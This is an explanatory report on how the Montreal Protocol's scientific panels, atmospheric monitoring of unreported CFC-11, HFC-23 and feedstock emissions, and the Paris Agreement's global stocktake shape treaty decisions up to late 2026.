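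The 2022 assessment includes these comparisons:

| If the world... | Effect |
|---|---|
| ended emissions from ozone-depleting chemicals used as raw materials (feedstocks) | EESC at middle latitudes returns to its 1980 value almost 4 years earlier |
| ended emissions of methyl bromide from fumigating traded goods | the same return comes 2 years earlier |
| ended emissions of dichloromethane, a short-lived solvent | the ozone layer regains about 1 Dobson unit |
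| cut nitrous oxide emissions by 3% on average over 2023–2070 | the ozone layer gains about 0.5 Dobson units over that period |

Dobson units measure the total ozone overhead, which averages roughly 300 units. The scientists use them for dichloromethane because that gas disappears within months, so ending its emissions at any time would quickly undo the damage. EESC does not include nitrous oxide because it contains no chlorine or bromine.

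The panel gives the effect of ending a source completely but doesn't recommend doing so. That may be impossible or very expensive, so the parties have to weigh the effect against TEAP's advice on alternatives. But the panel expresses the effect as a date, which is much easier to argue about than a concentration. A delegate who defends an exemption for methyl bromide can see that it delays the ozone layer's recovery by two years.

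Recovery dates for chlorine and for ozone are easy to confuse. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) examines feedstocks, which the Protocol exempts. It estimates that their emissions could delay recovery at middle latitudes by 7 years, to about 2073, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). But the 2022 assessment projects that ozone outside the polar regions will return to its 1980 level around 2040. The 2073 date appears to be for chlorine. Ozone can recover sooner because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone there.

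The panels' findings do not always lead to controls. The Protocol covers neither nitrous oxide nor dichloromethane, so the parties would have to amend it to limit either. In July 2026 Lesotho asked the parties to request more information from the panels on nitrous oxide, which it called the last uncontrolled ozone-depleting substance. It withdrew the proposal during the meeting, though it may raise the subject again. Agriculture is the main source of nitrous oxide, and limits would affect far more people than a change of refrigerant. Because the parties set the panels' questions, they can also choose not to ask an awkward one.

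### From the 1989 reports to the London schedule

The 1987 Protocol required developed countries to halve their consumption of five CFCs by mid-1998 and freeze their consumption of three halons, where consumption means production plus imports minus exports. The parties convened the first panels soon afterwards, and the panels reported in 1989, in time for the review due in 1990.

The scientists found that the controls were much too weak. The air held about 3 parts per billion of chlorine, and they calculated that this would at least double during the next century even if every country complied. CFCs last for decades, so the amount in the air would keep rising even if emissions were halved. To restore the Antarctic ozone layer, countries would have to stop emitting CFCs and halons altogether. They would also have to stop emitting carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, two solvents that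 the Protocol did not then cover.

The parties knew from that finding how far to cut, but not how fast they could do it. The technology panel, which was then separate from the economic panel, judged that countries could cut the controlled CFCs by at least 95% by 2000 with technology that already existed or was close to ready. After months of preparatory talks, the parties met in London in June 1990 and agreed to end consumption of these CFCs in developed countries by 2000. Thirteen countries, including Australia, Canada and West Germany, declared that they would stop by 1997.

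The London package, agreed on a single day, used both procedures. The parties used an adjustment to tighten the limits on the CFCs and halons already in the Protocol, and it took effect about eight months later, in March 1991. They used an amendment to add ten more CFCs and the two solvents. The amendment came into force in August 1992, more than two years after it was agreed, and at first bound only the countries that had ratified it.

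In 1991 the scientists reported that ozone was thinning over the middle latitudes in spring and summer as well as in winter, which meant that more people would be exposed to strong sunlight. At their meeting in Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties brought the dates forward again. These were the successive limits for developed countries, relative to 1986:

| Agreed in | CFCs | Halons |
|---|---|---|
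| Montreal, 1987 | 50% cut by mid-1998 | Freeze from 1992 |
| London, 1990 | 50% cut by 1995, 85% by 1997, end by 2000 | 50% cut by 1995, end by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% cut by 1994, end by 1996 | End by 1994 |

Both phase-outs allowed exemptions for essential uses, and developing countries had later deadlines. Within five years, the parties had replaced the requirement to halve CFCs with a complete phase-out, due two and a half years earlier than the halving had been. They did not have to negotiate a new treaty each time.

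NOAA's chronology of assessments and policy decisions also lists six meetings between 1990 and 2007 at which the parties adopted adjustments. Five took place the year after a scientific assessment, and the other, in 1997, took place three years after one. We would expect this timing if the reports prompted the decisions, but it does not prove that they did. Both the reports and the meetings followed a schedule, and in the late 1980s the discovery of the ozone hole and industry's change of position were also pushing governments towards stricter limits.

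### The 2026 assessment

The four-yearly reports now in preparation are due at the Secretariat by the end of 2026, and the parties will consider them in 2027. The timetable that NOAA gives for the science report shows how long the work takes:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Scientists comment on a discussion paper; the panel chooses lead authors |
| April 2025 | Authors submit rough drafts and meet in York |
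| September–October 2025 | Outside experts review the first full draft |
| January 2026 | Authors submit the second draft |
| April 2026 | Outside experts review it |
| 1 June 2026 | Journals must have accepted all papers that the authors cite |
| 20–24 July 2026 | Experts meet in Geneva to finish the executive summary |
| September 2026 | The summary is due |
| 31 December 2026 | The full report is due |

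The summary comes out about four months after the cut-off for new papers, compared with more than six months for the IPCC's 2021 report. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the summary at 55 pages and says the full report will follow at the end of the year. Two of the four co-chairs, David Fahey of NOAA and Bonfils Safari of the University of Rwanda, also led the 2022 assessment.

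In 2022 the panel expected total ozone overhead to return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 on average elsewhere. More recent estimates for the Antarctic are less exact. Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery* (2025) reports that NASA and NOAA put recovery in the late 2060s, and ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gives the 2070s. Both estimates come from the agencies' yearly reports on the ozone hole, which are separate from the panel's assessment.

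The size of the hole in a single year is weak evidence about any of these dates. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, and an unusually strong ring of winds around the pole prolonged the loss that year. According to ABC Audio, Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, said the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances had been as plentiful as they were at their peak in 2000.

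The 2022 dates depend heavily on projections of chlorine and other gases, because there is little direct evidence yet that total ozone has increased outside the Antarctic. The panel had low confidence in the signs of an increase there since 1996. Ozone is recovering in the upper stratosphere, as models predict. The models also show a small recovery in the lower stratosphere at middle latitudes, but the measurements do not. The scientists consider it essential to explain this difference, and several of the satellite instruments that could help are near the end of their service.

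### Paying for the phase-outs: Kigali, November 2026

When the parties tightened the controls in London, they also created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay developing countries the extra cost of complying. A factory that makes refrigerators with CFCs, for example, might need new equipment to use another gas. China and India joined the Protocol after the parties had agreed to the Fund. An executive committee with seven members from richer countries and seven from developing countries oversees the spending.

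The parties refill the Fund every three years, and they ask TEAP how much it will need. Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2026) gives the panel's estimates for 2027–2029, in millions of dollars:

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Phasing out HCFCs, an earlier generation of CFC substitutes | 451 | 573 |
| Phasing down HFCs | 702–781 | 970–1,053 |
| National ozone offices and standard activities | 129 | 129 |
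| Total | 1,282–1,361 | 1,672–1,755 |

Most of the difference comes from whether the Fund spreads the HFC money out or pays more of it early. In July, governments spent several days questioning TEAP's members about these figures. Canada, Japan, the European Union and the US wanted estimates based on what countries actually consume rather than on the maximum the rules allow. TEAP told the US that it had followed the method in the parties' instructions. It conceded to Japan that it had been optimistic in assuming that all 19 developing countries still outside the Kigali Amendment would ratify it. Indonesia, Türkiye, China and Lebanon wanted contributions to match the needs that TEAP had identified. The parties then asked the panel for further calculations before the autumn.

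At their meeting in Kigali from 2 to 7 November, they agreed on 695 million dollars. The Ozone Secretariat says 360 million of this is new money and 335 million is unspent money that the Fund carries over. The total is a little over half of TEAP's lowest estimate. It is also 28% less than the record 965 million for 2024–2026, which the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had recommended roughly matching, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

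The large carry-over gives some support to Australia and the US, which had argued that the previous sum far exceeded what developing countries needed. But money can also go unspent because a country lacks the staff to run its projects, so a surplus doesn't show that the need was small. If the new sum proves too low, developing countries will have less reason to accept stricter dates the next time an assessment suggests them.

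The parties also reduced the panels' workload to save money. They agreed to restructure TEAP's committee on medical and chemical uses, and to have the committees on methyl bromide and foams report every two years unless the parties need something sooner. There will be fewer in-person technical meetings, and TEAP will present its progress report online. At the July talks, the head of the Secretariat had warned that on current trends the trust fund that pays for the Protocol's operations would fall below its required reserve by 2031, and that the Secretariat would then be unable to do its work.

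## How are emissions found that nobody reports?

The production and trade figures that countries report under the Montreal Protocol can be wrong because a factory may hide its production from the government, and the government may not check carefully. But much of what these factories make ends up in the air, where researchers can measure it without asking anyone for data.

Researchers can find unreported emissions of a gas by comparing two estimates. They make a bottom-up estimate by adding up the amounts that countries and firms report and calculating how much should have escaped. They then measure the gas's concentration at remote sites and calculate how much people must have emitted to produce it, which gives a top-down estimate. If the top-down estimate is much higher, either the reports are incomplete or the assumptions about leakage are wrong. This check requires a quantity that every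 source adds to and that outsiders can sample, which may be hard to find for the use of AI.

### From concentrations to emissions

The simplest top-down method treats the atmosphere as a single, well-mixed box:

yearly change in burden = emissions − burden ÷ lifetime

The burden is the total mass of the gas in the air, and the lifetime is how long the gas lasts on average before something destroys it. For CFCs, that is sunlight in the stratosphere. This is the bathtub sum again, except that the outflow now depends on how full the tub is. Rearranged, it gives the emissions:

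emissions = yearly change in burden + burden ÷ lifetime

The measurements for CFC-11 come from Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*. Between 2002 and 2012 its concentration averaged about 247 parts per trillion and fell by 2.1 a year. Between mid-2015 and mid-2017 it was about 230 and fell by only 1.0 a year. One part per trillion of CFC-11, spread through the whole atmosphere, weighs about 24,000 tonnes. With a lifetime of 57.5 years, the sums are as follows, with masses in thousands of tonnes:

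| | 2002–2012 | Mid-2015 to mid-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration (parts per trillion) | 247 | 230 |
| Burden | 5,930 | 5,520 |
| Destroyed each year (burden ÷ 57.5) | 103 | 96 |
| Yearly change in burden | −50 | −24 |
| Emissions | 53 | 72 |

The evidence of new emissions is that the concentration fell too slowly. With no emissions, it would have dropped by about 4 parts per trillion a year. In 2002–2012 emissions replaced about half of what sunlight destroyed, and by 2015–2017 they replaced three quarters. The concentration still fell in both periods, so someone who looked only at its direction would have seen steady progress.

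Montzka and colleagues used a slightly more realistic model, with separate boxes for the stratosphere and for the lower atmosphere of each hemisphere. They estimated emissions at 54,000 tonnes a year for 2002–2012 and 67,000 for 2014–2016, each give or take 3,000. The increase was 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, or about 25%. These margins are one standard deviation, so the true value has roughly a two-in-three chance of lying within them. The one-box result for the later period is higher partly because it covers slightly different years, and partly because an error of 0.2 parts per trillion a year in the rate of decline, less than a thousandth of the concentration, changes the estimate by about 5,000 tonnes.

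The lifetime is also uncertain. The best estimate at the time was 52 years, with a range of 43 to 67. Using 52 years raises the one-box emissions estimates by about 10,000 tonnes in each period, to 64,000 and 82,000 tonnes, but hardly changes the increase between them. Researchers can therefore be more certain that emissions rose than of how large they were.

### Ruling out other explanations

Under the Protocol, countries had to stop making CFCs for nearly all uses by 2010. By 2007 they were reporting less than 3,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year. The gas was still leaking from the "bank", the CFC-11 already in insulating foam and old cooling equipment. The bank held about 1.4 million tonnes in 2008. As it emptied, the atmospheric concentration should have fallen 1.5 to 2 times as fast as before. Instead it fell at a steady rate until 2012, and then at about half that rate.

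Montzka described the uneven decline at two conferences in 2016. The titles of his talks left open whether changes in the atmosphere could explain it. If less air moves between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere, the concentration of CFC-11 near the ground falls more slowly even if emissions don't rise. To test this, Montzka and colleagues ran detailed atmospheric models with the actual winds of those years. When they held emissions constant after 2012, the simulated concentration fell faster than the real one. They concluded that the winds might explain up to half of the apparent increase in emissions.

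Changes in the winds poorly explained the growing difference in CFC-11 between the hemispheres. Most CFC-11 comes from the northern hemisphere, and air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so the north always has slightly more. After 2012 that difference grew by 50%. Slower mixing could have caused this only if the exchange time had lengthened from 1.1 to 1.7 years, but measurements of other industrial gases ruled out a change of even a tenth.

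Some of the air that reaches Mauna Loa in Hawaii in autumn comes from eastern Asia and carries extra HCFC-22 and dichloromethane, which the region emits in large amounts. After 2012, the concentration of CFC-11 in the autumn air samples began to rise and fall with those of the other two gases.

Old foam was another possible source, but it seemed an improbable one because the share of the bank that escaped each year would have had to double in 15 years. Demolition of old buildings should also have raised emissions first in rich countries, which used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, yet US emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 and not reporting it. They could say only that much of it seemed to come from eastern Asia.

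### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Remote stations are good for estimating global totals because local pollution rarely reaches them, but the same isolation makes it hard to trace a source with them. Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol told Eos that the signal becomes more diffuse the further it travels. He and his colleagues therefore used two stations much closer to the suspected source, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan.

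Both stations had recorded spikes in CFC-11 when plumes of pollution passed over, and the spikes grew after 2012. Stations in Europe, North America and Australia recorded no such growth, and their records were consistent with falling emissions nearby, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*.

To map the emissions behind the spikes, the researchers used weather data to simulate where the air in each sample had been over the preceding days. From this they worked out how strongly emissions from each area would have affected that sample. They then looked for the pattern of emissions that best matched all the samples together.

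Their results, published in May 2019, put annual emissions from eastern China in 2014–2017 about 7,000 tonnes above those of 2008–2012, plus or minus 3,000. Most of this increase came from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces, according to the researchers' Dialogue Earth article, *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. The increase from eastern China accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise. Nobody has established where the rest came from. Some of it may have come from elsewhere in China, because the two stations can reliably detect emissions only from the eastern part of the country, where about 35% of its people live.

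### Inspections and the fall in emissions

In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency and the New York Times investigated on the ground and reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11. The Chinese government carried out inspections in late 2018 and in 2019, closed some illegal plants and announced stricter enforcement. But inspectors found far too little CFC-11 production to explain the emissions.

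The concentration of CFC-11 then began to fall faster, and by early 2020 it was dropping by about 1% a year, the fastest rate since regular measurements began in the 1970s. Global emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, which was 10,000 ± 3,000 tonnes below the 2014–2017 average. The pandemic cannot have caused this, because emissions fell before the shutdowns of 2020.

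CFC-11 emissions started to rise around 2013, and the first paper reporting the rise appeared about five years later, in May 2018. Emissions were back to their earlier level by the end of 2019, less than two years after the paper.

Some of the correction may have begun before the scientists published their findings. Eastern China had also been emitting unexpectedly large amounts of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, and of CFC-12, which factories can make in the same process. Emissions of both fell one or two years before CFC-11 emissions did. This suggests that production was already falling in 2017 and 2018, so some factories may have stopped before the first paper appeared. The inspections and publicity probably still helped, especially by discouraging anyone from starting again.

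Much of the illegal CFC-11 probably went into foam, which leaks for decades, so some of the damage is still to come. Researchers estimate that by the start of 2020 illegal production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the bank, the stock of CFC-11 that has not yet escaped. The range is wide because nobody knows how much the factories made.

The seriousness of the episode depends mainly on how long it would have lasted. EFCTC, which represents European fluorocarbon manufacturers, argued in 2018 that the extra emissions added only about 1% to stratospheric chlorine and would not significantly affect ozone recovery even if they continued. Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Maryland, told the Associated Press (2018) that recovery would be under threat if the production went on. Researchers later calculated that if production had stopped for good by 2019,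 it would add at most 60 parts per trillion of chlorine to the atmosphere, less than 2.5% of the total from other gases. If production had continued and kept emissions at their 2002–2016 average, it would have added about 300 parts per trillion by 2100. The manufacturers' reassurance was right for a few years of emissions but would not have held for several decades.

Researchers can also use the method to confirm that a country has kept its promises. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents its results as evidence that China has phased out the gas.

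### HFC-23: a gap that has not closed

HFC-23 is mainly an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for non-stick plastics. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-23 warms the planet more than 10,000 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide, though it does not harm the ozone layer. The Kigali Amendment requires countries to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable.

In 2020 Rigby and other researchers used air measurements to estimate that the world had emitted about 15,900 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2018, more than in any earlier year. If China and India had made all the cuts they reported, emissions should have fallen by almost 90% between 2014 and 2017.

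The parties then asked the panels about HFC-23 every year from 2023 to 2025. The science panel produced a report in September 2025, and TEAP (2026) scheduled another for September 2026. The difference between reported and measured emissions was still a concern when the parties met in Kigali that November, according to KT Press.

Some HFC-23 may form in the air as newer refrigerants break down. The science panel has estimated how much, but EFCTC, which represents manufacturers, considers the estimate too high and puts the amount at less than 17 tonnes in 2022. If EFCTC is right, this source is negligible and most of the missing HFC-23 must come from elsewhere, probably factories.

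The gap may have lasted longer than the one for CFC-11 because the offence is harder to prove. Making new CFC-11 for foam was illegal, so inspectors could close any plant they found making it. HFC-23 comes from lawful factories, so inspectors have to establish how much of it each factory captures and destroys over the whole year. Measurements from hundreds of kilometres away may show that a region emits too much, but they rarely show which factory is responsible.

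### Feedstocks: the wrong loss rate

Nobody needed to hide feedstocks, the ozone-depleting chemicals that factories turn into other products. Countries report their feedstock production every year, as the Protocol requires, but they do not have to limit it. This exemption seemed harmless because in the early 1990s TEAP estimated that well-run plants lost only about 0.5% of what they produced, and it expected these emissions to decline.

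Both expectations proved wrong. Reimann and colleagues now estimate typical feedstock losses at 3.6%, rather than the 0.5% originally assumed, and losses of carbon tetrachloride at 4.3%. Feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024.

Researchers noticed the problem when tens of thousands of tonnes of carbon tetrachloride still entered the air each year after 2010, although the parties had by then banned the uses that release it. They added up the expected feedstock losses, the carbon tetrachloride that forms as a by-product of making PVC plastic, and leaks from landfills and other old sites, but the total was too small to account for the emissions.

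For the other feedstocks, dividing the emissions inferred from the air by the production that countries had reported gave losses of 2–4%. A bottom-up estimate gave 3.6%, with 2.5% lost during production, 0.5% during distribution and 0.6% when factories convert the chemical into something else. Because the two estimates agree, an error in either method is less likely to explain the high figure.

Some of the growth comes from products meant to help the climate. Factories use carbon tetrachloride to make hydrofluoroolefins, refrigerants that are replacing the HFCs the parties are phasing down, and HCFC-142b to make a plastic for electric-car batteries. Unless factories control leaks better, making cleaner refrigerants and cars will delay the recovery of the ozone layer.

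Reimann and colleagues estimate that chlorine will return to its 1980 level 7 years later if feedstock losses continue at the present rate than if they are 0.5%. The range is 6 to 11 years, and the estimate depends on demand forecasts that could easily be wrong, since most of the growth in the main projection stops after 2034. If use of every feedstock kept growing or shrinking at its recent rate until 2050, the delay would be well over 10 years. The loss rate for halon-1301 is also disputed. TEAP has discussed 26%, which would add another 4 years, but Reimann and colleagues find no conclusive evidence for it and use 3.6%.

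The same leaks would also warm the climate. By mid-century the excess would be equivalent to about 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which the University of Bristol's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* compares with the current emissions of a country like France.

The projected date of ozone recovery can move later even if nobody has emitted more. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* describes a study of why the date moved from 2049, in a 2006 report, to 2066 in the 2022 assessment. Feedstocks and leaking equipment account for some of the delay, but so do new modelling assumptions and revised estimates of how long the gases last. If a gas lasts longer than scientists thought, the amount already in the air will take longer to disappear.

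### Few stations and few funders

Reimann and colleagues estimated global emissions from measurements at 15 sites, including Alaska, Ireland, Barbados, Tasmania and the South Pole. None is on the mainland of Asia, Africa or South America. This barely affects estimates of the global total, because long-lived gases spread everywhere, but an illegal factory in a region with no station nearby could raise the total without anyone being able to locate it. The researchers who traced CFC-11 to eastern China were fortunate that Gosan and Hateruma already had years of records when emissions rose. Their work also exposed shortcomings in the networks that detect regional emissions, according to The Conversation (2019), and more stations would allow researchers to identify violations sooner.

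Two networks supply most of the global data on these gases. NOAA runs one. The other, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), is international, but NASA has long paid for much of it, with further support from countries such as Britain and Australia. A cut in American science budgets could therefore weaken both.

Having two networks helps researchers catch errors they might miss with only one. From 2008 to 2012, some of NOAA's instruments showed CFC-11 falling about 0.2 parts per trillion a year faster than AGAGE's did. By the one-box calculation, that difference equals about 5,000 tonnes of emissions a year, more than a third of the increase that Montzka and colleagues later reported. Most of the discrepancy disappeared when NOAA revised its calibration in 2016.

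The number of ground stations that measure ozone itself is also falling. In September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Satellites cover far more of the world, but their instruments drift as they age, and researchers use the ground stations to correct the drift.

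## What does the global stocktake review?

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can respond to an assessment by tightening limits that bind them all, but the parties to the Paris Agreement cannot. After each global stocktake, every government decides for itself what to do about the collective shortfall.

### Three phases and a rule against naming countries

The secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) has collected the relevant legal texts in UNFCCC's *Compilation of mandates and provisions related to the Global stocktake* (2023). Article 14 of the Agreement allows the parties to change the five-yearly schedule, and it requires them to judge their progress "in the light of equity and the best available science". The working rules come from decision 19/CMA.1, which the parties adopted in December 2018. It divides the stocktake into three phases:

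| Phase | What happens | Who leads it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting information | Governments, UN bodies and others send in reports, and the secretariat summarises them | The chairs of the two permanent negotiating bodies |
| Technical assessment | Experts and governments discuss the evidence at round tables and workshops | Two co-facilitators, one from a developed and one from a developing country |
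| Political consideration | Ministers and negotiators discuss what the findings imply and prepare a decision, a declaration or both | The conference presidencies and the same two chairs |

The first phase must end at least six months before the last one, unless critical new information appears. The co-facilitators write up the technical phase in a factual report, which governments don't approve line by line as they do an IPCC summary. Governments negotiate the political outcome and adopt it by consensus.

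The parties review cuts in emissions, adaptation to the warming already happening, and support for poorer countries with money, technology and training. They may also consider loss and damage, meaning harm that adaptation can't prevent, and the side effects of climate policy, which matter a lot to countries that depend on oil exports. The evidence includes the IPCC's latest reports, countries' own reports, and submissions from UN agencies, regional institutions and campaign groups.

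The global stocktake must review the parties as a group. Under the 2018 decision, its outputs must "have no individual Party focus" and must not prescribe policy. The co-facilitators can therefore report that the world's plans fall billions of tonnes short of what the temperature goal requires, but not which parties' plans are too weak.

### Where the obligations stop

Governments designed the stocktake as one step in a process. Countries report their emissions and actions, scientists and officials assess the total, and governments use the result to write stronger national plans (NDCs). Some of these steps are compulsory, but none requires a government to cut emissions further.

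| Step | What a government must do | What it can avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Submit an emissions inventory and an account of its progress | Penalties for reporting late |
| Expert review | Let outside experts examine its report | Any verdict on whether its target is high enough |
| Stocktake | Take part in a collective review | Any finding about itself |
| New NDC | Submit one every five years, "informed by" the stocktake | Raising its target by any particular amount |
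| Carrying it out | Adopt policies that aim at the target | Liability for missing the target |

The reports in the first row are called biennial transparency reports. The first were due at the end of 2024, though the least developed countries and small island states may choose when to submit theirs. The expert reviewers check whether a country has followed the reporting rules and how far it has carried out its NDC, and they point out what it could improve. They are not allowed to judge whether the NDC was adequate. In the stocktake, the parties consider only whether all the plans together are adequate, so there is no official procedure for judging whether an individual country's plan is enough.

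Each new NDC is supposed to go further than the last, but nobody has the authority to reject one that doesn't. A compliance committee can ask a government why it has failed to submit a plan or a report. The Agreement requires the committee to be non-punitive, so it can do little more than offer help or publish the failure.

The chain is also slow. Governments adopted the first stocktake's findings in 2023 and were due to submit new plans in 2025. Those plans mainly set targets for 2035.

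### The first stocktake, 2021–2023

Work on the stocktake began at the Glasgow climate conference in November 2021. The technical dialogue met three times between June 2022 and June 2023, and the co-facilitators published their synthesis in September 2023. The IPCC had finished its sixth assessment that March, just in time for it to serve as the main scientific evidence.

The co-facilitators concluded that the Paris Agreement had led almost every country to set climate goals, but that emissions were not on track to meet the temperature goal. They estimated that, under the plans at the time, emissions in 2030 would be 20.3–23.9 billion tonnes of CO₂ equivalent above a path to 1.5 °C. To close this gap, the world would have to cut emissions by 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035, compared with 2019. They also found that most adaptation was piecemeal and unevenly spread between regions.

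In December 2023 governments adopted a decision based on these findings at COP28, the UN climate conference in Dubai. It called on countries to contribute to tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030 and to doubling the yearly rate of improvement in energy efficiency, from about 2% to about 4%. It also called for "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". Earlier conferences had mentioned coal, but none had adopted a text that covered oil and gas as well. UN News, republished by allAfrica (2026), credits the stocktake with helping to bring about these agreements.

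The targets are global, and the decision leaves each country to contribute in a "nationally determined manner". No country has an assigned share of the tripling, so nobody can show that a government that builds few wind farms has broken the promise.

### Did the national plans change?

Most governments missed the original February 2025 deadline for new NDCs, and by the end of September only 60 of 193 parties had submitted or announced a target for 2035, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. The count had reached 122 when the parties met in Belém, Brazil, that November, according to UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2026). A year later it was 167.

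In October 2026 the secretariat added up the plans it had received by the end of August. The 127 plans covered 154 parties because the European Union and its 27 members submit a single plan. If governments carry them out, global emissions in 2035 will be 6% below their 2019 level, or 9% if poorer countries also get the support that parts of their plans depend on, according to Business Standard's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026). The stocktake had called for a 60% cut. The Straits Times' *World’s climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what’s needed* (2026) reports that even staying below 2 °C would require a 37% cut.

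The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) makes a separate estimate every year in its *Emissions Gap Report*. In the 2026 edition it compares the plans with the lowest path it still considers possible, on which warming passes 1.5 °C, peaks at 1.7–1.8 °C around mid-century and then falls. On that path emissions would have to be 45% lower in 2035 than in 2025, while the plans would lower them by 11–15%, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, so for 2035 the sums are:

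- the path: 58.4 × 0.55 ≈ 32 billion tonnes
- the plans: 58.4 × 0.85 to 58.4 × 0.89 ≈ 50–52 billion tonnes
- the gap: about 18–20 billion tonnes

Much of the difference between UNEP's 11–15% and the secretariat's 6–9% comes from their different starting years. UNEP estimates that emissions have recently grown by about 0.8% a year. At that rate, emissions 6–9% below the 2019 level would be 10–13% below the 2025 level.

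Estimates of warming depend even more on what the modellers assume. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives UNEP's projections, and a research group that tracks governments' climate policies publishes its own in Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). These are their figures for 2100:

| If governments... | UNEP | Climate Action Tracker |
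|---|---|---|
| keep to current policies | 2.8 °C | 2.7 °C |
| meet their NDC targets and make similar efforts afterwards | 2.6 °C | 2.6 °C |
| also meet their longer-term targets | 2.1 °C | 2.1 °C |
| also meet every other target they have announced | – | 1.9 °C |

The UNEP and Climate Action Tracker estimates agree a little more closely than they should, because UNEP normally gives the level that warming has a 66% chance of staying below, while Climate Action Tracker gives a middle estimate. The secretariat's own range of 1.7–2.3 °C assumes that governments meet both their NDCs and their long-term targets. Most of the long-term targets are for net zero emissions around 2050, when few of the politicians who set them will still be in office.

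Climate Action Tracker comes closest to a before-and-after test of the plans. Its estimate of warming under the NDCs alone was 2.6 °C both before and after the round of 2035 targets. After the round closed, its estimate for current policies was back at its 2021–2024 level of 2.7 °C, having dipped to 2.6 °C the year before. The group describes collective climate action as stalled for five years, a period that includes the whole first stocktake and the time since.

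UNEP's yearly figures changed more, though mostly for other reasons. In 2024 it projected 2.6–2.8 °C of warming if governments carried out their NDCs. *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) lowered UNEP's projection to 2.3–2.5 °C, but a change of method accounted for 0.1 °C of the improvement, and UNEP expected the American withdrawal from the Agreement to cancel another 0.1 °C. It concluded that the new plans themselves had "barely moved the needle". In 2026 the projection went back up to 2.6 °C. Anne Olhoff, who co-wrote the report, attributed the rise to the US withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

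In Belém, governments cited projected warming of 2.3–2.5 °C as evidence of "significant collective progress" from the more than 4 °C that some researchers had projected before 2015. Some of that decline is real, since solar and wind power became much cheaper and many countries adopted climate laws. Most of it happened before the first stocktake had produced anything.

The US withdrawal also distorted the gap between what countries have pledged and what their policies will achieve, which seemed to narrow in 2026. The US had been far from meeting its pledge. Once it had no pledge, UNEP used its current policies instead, so there was no longer an American shortfall to count. Mail & Guardian reports that without this change there was little overall progress. Anyone who looks only at a group's total can mistake a member's departure for progress.

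The first stocktake may have had more effect on what the plans cover than on how much they cut. The parties noted in Belém that recent NDCs included targets for whole economies and for all greenhouse gases, which the Dubai decision had encouraged. Governments were describing their own plans, but the description is easy to check, and plans with such targets are easier to add up. Nobody can rule out that the 2035 targets would have been even weaker without the stocktake, because every country took part and there is no comparison group. But the evidence does rule out a large improvement of the kind the stocktake had called for.

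### Antalya, November 2026

Governments launched the second stocktake on 18 November 2026 at COP31 in Antalya, Türkiye. It should end at COP33 in 2028, two years before the next NDCs are due. It will have evidence that the first one lacked, because countries had hardly begun to submit transparency reports in 2023. By mid-November 2026 the secretariat had 140 of them, and experts had finished reviewing 112.

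Those counts and the 167 new NDCs appear in the draft of the conference's main political text, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), which the parties never adopted. By adopting it, they would have acknowledged that warming will probably pass 1.5 °C within a few years and that their current plans lead to about 2.6 °C.

In Belém, the parties set up yearly dialogues in 2026 and 2027 on how countries are carrying out the results of the first stocktake, with a meeting of ministers in November 2027. They agreed that the dialogues would be "non-prescriptive", so ministers will tell each other about their difficulties but won't have to answer for them. Reports on these talks will go into the second stocktake. The parties also asked for more time for the political phase.

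Countries brought their old disagreements to the launch. *Global Stock Take 2 at COP31* (Roychowdhury, 2026) describes developed countries pressing for a faster exit from fossil fuels and developing countries asking for grants, technology and a fair division of the work. Countries also disagree over whether the IPCC's next reports should be ready by 2028.

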